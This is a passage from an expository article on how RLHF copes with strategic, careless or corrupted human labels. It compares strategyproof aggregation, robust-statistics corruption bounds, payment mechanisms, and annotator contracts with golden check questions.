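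Researchers usually train reward models on the assumption that a labeler chooses response A over response B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is A's reward minus B's. If g is 1, the labeler chooses A 73 per cent of the time, and if g is 3, 95 per cent. The learner therefore infers how strong a preference is from how consistently the labeler chooses. A labeler who mildly prefers short answers can fake a strong preference by choosing the shorter one every time.

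### One labeler with an agenda

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who want the policy to serve their own tastes. Each response has d features, such as accuracy or humour, and each of k labelers gives every feature a weight. A labeler's reward is the weighted sum of the features, and the learner wants the policy with the highest average reward across labelers, called welfare. Labelers misreport by choosing between responses as if they had different weights.

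Suppose one labeler values only accuracy and another only humour. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on humour. A's total reward is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the learner should choose A. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike humour as much as the second likes it, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and the learner chooses B, which raises the first labeler's reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

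A labeler can do far more damage by overstating a preference for a feature nobody cares about. In a version of the paper's example, nine labelers each give accuracy a weight of 1/9, and a tenth cares only about mentions of a certain product. The learner allows weights of up to 1. Response A scores 0.98 on accuracy, while B scores 0.99 on rhyme, 0.01 on product mentions and 0 on accuracy. If the tenth labeler falsely reports a weight of 1 on rhyme, B's reported total is 0.99, just above A's 0.98. The learner chooses B, and the true total reward falls from 0.98 to 0.01.

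This works only because the other nine labelers give accuracy so little weight. If each gave accuracy a weight of 1, A's total would be 8.82, and no single labeler could overturn it.

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to all labelers' comparisons, without estimating separate weights for each labeler. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), when labelers differ in unobserved ways, this implicitly amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others the voters rank below it. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, and labelers can do the same by rejecting the rival in every comparison.

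### Why strategyproof methods can do so badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is 1 per cent for 100 labelers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under this theorem, if voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules without randomness are dictatorships, which always choose one particular voter's favourite.

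1. Give each response a feature of its own, so that labelers can rank the responses in any order.
2. Let each labeler's reward be 1 for their favourite response, just under 1 for their second choice and almost 0 for the rest.
3. A strategyproof RLHF method is now a strategyproof voting rule, so it either follows a dictator or only ever chooses between two responses.
4. If it follows a dictator, suppose that everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last and the dictator's second choice first. The method picks a response with a total reward of about 1, although another has a total of almost k.
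5. If only two responses can ever win, suppose that nobody likes either of them. The total reward is then almost 0.

Choosing a dictator at random doesn't help. If the labelers all have different favourites but share a second choice, this random choice again gives a total of about 1 instead of almost k.

The limit applies to the worst case. A dictator does little harm when labelers mostly agree. The theorem also did not apply to the median in the five-store example, because single-peaked preferences rule out most rankings.

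### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the limit by assuming that the average feature values a policy can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. The learner can then raise or lower each feature's average without affecting the others. If it knows the weights, the best policy maximizes the features with positive weights and minimizes those with negative weights.

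Their algorithm works as follows.

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that person's n comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, with a radius of order √(d/n).
3. Take the median weight for each feature, and repeat this for every combination of weights in the confidence sets.
4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

If the learner knew the weights exactly, this would amount to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. The rule would then be exactly strategyproof. Labelers who want more humour, for example, would do best by voting for more, and exaggerating would give them no extra votes.

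With real comparisons, this is only approximately true. A labeler who slightly likes humour might exaggerate so that sampling error doesn't make the estimated weight negative. The gain from misreporting is at most of order κ√(d/n), where κ is larger if the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some possible policies.

The second bound says that welfare falls short of the best possible by at most order

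√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

apart from logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and the second from estimating the weights. The second becomes as small as the first only when n is about k³. For 100 labelers, that is a million comparisons each, ignoring constants.

The proof of the first term also appears to have a gap, because it assumes the median weight approaches the mean as the number of labelers grows. Suppose 60 per cent of labelers slightly dislike emojis, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 per cent love them, with a weight of 1. The mean weight is 0.34, so welfare is highest with as many emojis as possible. But the median is −0.1, so the algorithm removes them, however many labelers there are. The bound holds only if the mean and median weights are equal, or at least have the same sign.

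The hyperrectangle assumption is also hard to satisfy, since a response can hardly be both very brief and very thorough. It also excludes the cases behind the 1/k limit. When each response has its own feature, making one response more likely makes the others less likely, so the learner can't adjust the features separately. The same problem arose with the three departments that shared a budget, where the coordinate-wise median left all the money unspent.

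Ordinary RLHF can come close to the same kind of vote. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if labels contain no randomness, so that labelers can report the direction of a preference but not its strength, RLHF converges to a strategyproof vote on each issue. With truthful but noisy labels, the gap between RLHF and this vote shrinks exponentially as the labels become more precise, if labelers have clear preferences on every query.

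### The same labels as contaminated data

Researchers in robust statistics start from a single true reward function and treat labels that conflict with it as errors. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let an opponent inspect all the comparisons and change up to a fraction ε of them, including the responses as well as the labels. The learner sets aside the fraction ε of comparisons that fit the current reward model worst, refits the model to the rest and repeats. It then looks for a policy that does well under the estimated rewards.

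Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every comparison its own error term, which can account for a label that is improbable under the reward model. A penalty keeps most of these terms at zero. If s of N labels are bad, the squared error of the estimated rewards is at most of order s/N, plus a term that vanishes as N grows. The method is therefore consistent only if the share of bad labels shrinks to zero as N grows.

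*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters labels while training simulated robots. Suppose the reward model gives every correct label a probability of at least 90 per cent. A flipped label then has a probability of at most 10 per cent, so the learner can discard labels below that level and reverse the least plausible ones. This works when the right answer is nearly certain, but if people honestly split 60 to 40, no threshold separates errors from disagreement.

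If one labeler in ten misreports and everyone labels the same number of comparisons, ε is 10 per cent of the kn comparisons.

| Method | Main assumption | What remains with unlimited comparisons per labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Features are separately adjustable, and misreports serve the labeler | A welfare loss of order √(d/k), if mean and median weights agree |
| Mandal and colleagues, best case | One true reward, and comparisons that cover all features well | A reward loss of nearly order ε |
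| Mandal and colleagues, weaker coverage | One true reward | A reward loss of order √ε or ε^(1/4), depending on coverage |
| Bukharin and colleagues | One true reward, and only labels are corrupted | A squared error in the rewards of order ε |
| Cheng and colleagues | Correct labels are nearly certain | No bound on the policy |

The contamination bounds are informative only when far fewer than 10 per cent of labels are bad. At 10 per cent, √ε is 0.32 and ε^(1/4) is 0.56, and the bounds multiply these terms by factors that grow with the number of features. Mandal and colleagues' best-case bound requires such good coverage that, for single responses with features of length at most 1, it can apply only when there are eight or fewer features. Bukharin and colleagues' bound is at least 25 at this level, which is more than the largest error possible in their model.

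The pessimistic median does better if the tenth of labelers who misreport are pursuing their own interests, because they have little to gain from misreporting under the box assumption. It also somewhat resists sabotage. If the learner knows the reported weights exactly, ten saboteurs among 100 labelers can reverse the median's decision on a feature only if the other 90 are split more closely than 50 to 40.

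### Whose disagreement counts as an error?

The two kinds of theorem also use different measures of success. Kleine Buening and colleagues count every labeler's reward, whereas success in the contamination models is measured by a single reward. An honest labeler with unusual tastes is therefore part of the objective in the first case but may look like an outlier in the second, like the store that needed 18.

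Bukharin and colleagues' experiments show how hard it is to tell mistakes from honest differences of opinion. They applied their method to two public collections of human comparisons without adding any noise, and it flagged 1.2 per cent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 per cent of the summary labels as outliers. The resulting model beat the one it started from, which had already been fine-tuned on example responses, in 64 per cent of dialogue tests and 62 per cent of summary tests. The same training without the error terms won 60 and 58 per cent. But another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged the tests, and its judgements also matched the flagged labels less often than the others. The method may have removed mistakes or honest opinions that differed from Claude's judgements.

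A company has to decide what role labelers have before it can choose a model of their errors. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence about some fact, and deciding with authority as representatives of the public. If labelers are applying the company's definition of a harmful answer, any label that departs from it is an error whatever the motive, so the contamination model fits. A minority opinion is not an error when labelers represent the public, and the main worry is then that they will exaggerate. The paper recommends choosing the role separately for each dimension of a response.

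Some labels may not reflect an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF data sets. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Strategyproofness can't fix this, because people without a settled preference have nothing to report truthfully. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the errors lean in one direction, so they don't cancel out.

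### Charging for influence

When the people who supply preferences are also customers, the learner can charge them for their influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a platform that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The platform then maximises the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much.

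Without charges, a group that sees some value in every response always gains by understating the value of its least favourite. Sun and colleagues remove this incentive by adapting the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, so that each group pays for the loss it causes the others. Each group then does best by reporting both its size and its preferences truthfully.

To compute one group's charge, the platform must work out what the model would have been without that group, so n groups require n extra training runs. The platform can save money by using checkpoints from the main run instead, but it then loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Shorter extra runs preserve the guarantee but can make some charges negative.

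Sun and colleagues tested the charges on Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, using two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. The groups gained by exaggerating their preferences when there were no charges, but did best by reporting them honestly once the charges applied. However, the test covered only two simple ways of exaggerating, and the platform chose from a fixed set of blended models.

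In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) reward labelers with influence. In each round, labelers state the probability that one response is better than another. After seeing which response customers prefer, the learner reduces each labeler's weight by a fraction proportional to their squared error. A labeler who gave the preferred response an 80 per cent chance loses 0.04α of their weight, and one who gave it 20 per cent loses 0.64α, where α is a step size that the learner sets.

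The extra loss over T rounds, compared with always following the best labeler, is of order √T. It grows in proportion to T with a plain average or a median. The median fails because these labelers want the learner to select their report rather than to bring the result closer to their view. In equilibrium they all report the same number, which may be far from what any of them believes.

In Hao and Duan's model, labelers maximise their own weight, but a labeler's influence over the average depends on their share of the total weight. Forecasters who cared about their share had a reason to distort their reports even under squared error, so the scheme may not be truthful for labelers who want influence. The learner also needs to observe customers' real preferences after every round. The simulations used randomly generated preferences.

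### Contracts and check questions

Hired annotators may not care what the model does. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that annotators save effort by answering some comparisons at random. The annotators' work is hard to check because honest people disagree. If 70 per cent of people prefer one response, a careful annotator agrees with a careful expert 58 per cent of the time, and one who answers at random agrees 50 per cent of the time. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 300 comparisons.

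Liu and colleagues propose judging annotators by whether their own choices are consistent. Someone with stable tastes should be far more consistent than someone choosing at random. But Ghafouri and colleagues' results suggest that some careful annotators would fail this test, and an annotator who always picks the longer response could pass without reading anything.

The form of the contract also affects how much payoff the company loses because it can't observe effort directly. Liu and colleagues find that with n checked comparisons, this loss is of order 1/√(n log n) if annotators get a fixed bonus for passing a test, and 1/n if pay rises steadily with measured quality. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 reduces the loss about 14-fold with the bonus and 100-fold with quality-based pay. A bonus motivates extra effort only if the annotator might otherwise fail the test, and people who dislike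 that risk want more pay to accept it.

The company can also mix in check questions, known as golden questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that these should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. They used a reward model to help choose such questions from human preference data, then tested them on Prolific. The questions were better at revealing annotators' behaviour than a standard survey check that tells people which answer to give. Like planted errors, golden questions become less useful when annotators can recognise them or copy the answers from another AI.

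### Which model fits practice?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that the platform's contracts affect who does the labelling. For hired annotators, the evidence mainly suggests low effort. Suspected AI use was rare on Prolific but very common on Mechanical Turk, and workers on both platforms had an obvious reason to save time. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues cite research that found noise above 20 per cent in many preference data sets. It is unclear from that figure how much of the noise is carelessness and how much is honest disagreement, since two careful people would disagree 42 per cent of the time on a question that splits the public 70 to 30.

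The claim that labelers try to steer the model rests more on plausibility. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might promote narratives they favour. Hao and Duan point to users who give extreme ratings to move an average. The "miserable failure" campaign and the experiment with freelancers' résumés are better evidence that groups can and sometimes do coordinate to change a system's output. But neither measures how often people try this with the feedback that shapes a deployed language model. Ghafouri and colleagues' 2026 figures don't either, because they come from existing data sets and concern inconsistency rather than motive.

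A company that hires annotators to apply its own guidelines should therefore worry first about effort, which contracts and check questions address. A strategyproof rule would do little to help, because an annotator who doesn't care about the policy has no reason to read the responses, whatever the rule. The strategic model fits better when a few organisations share one language model, as in Sun and colleagues' example, because each has a clear stake in the result and a noticeable influence on it.

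Ratings from the public are harder to protect because users have a stake in the model and the company may not know how many people are behind the accounts. The pessimistic median gives a user no extra influence for exaggerating, but a user who opens 20 accounts still gets 20 votes.
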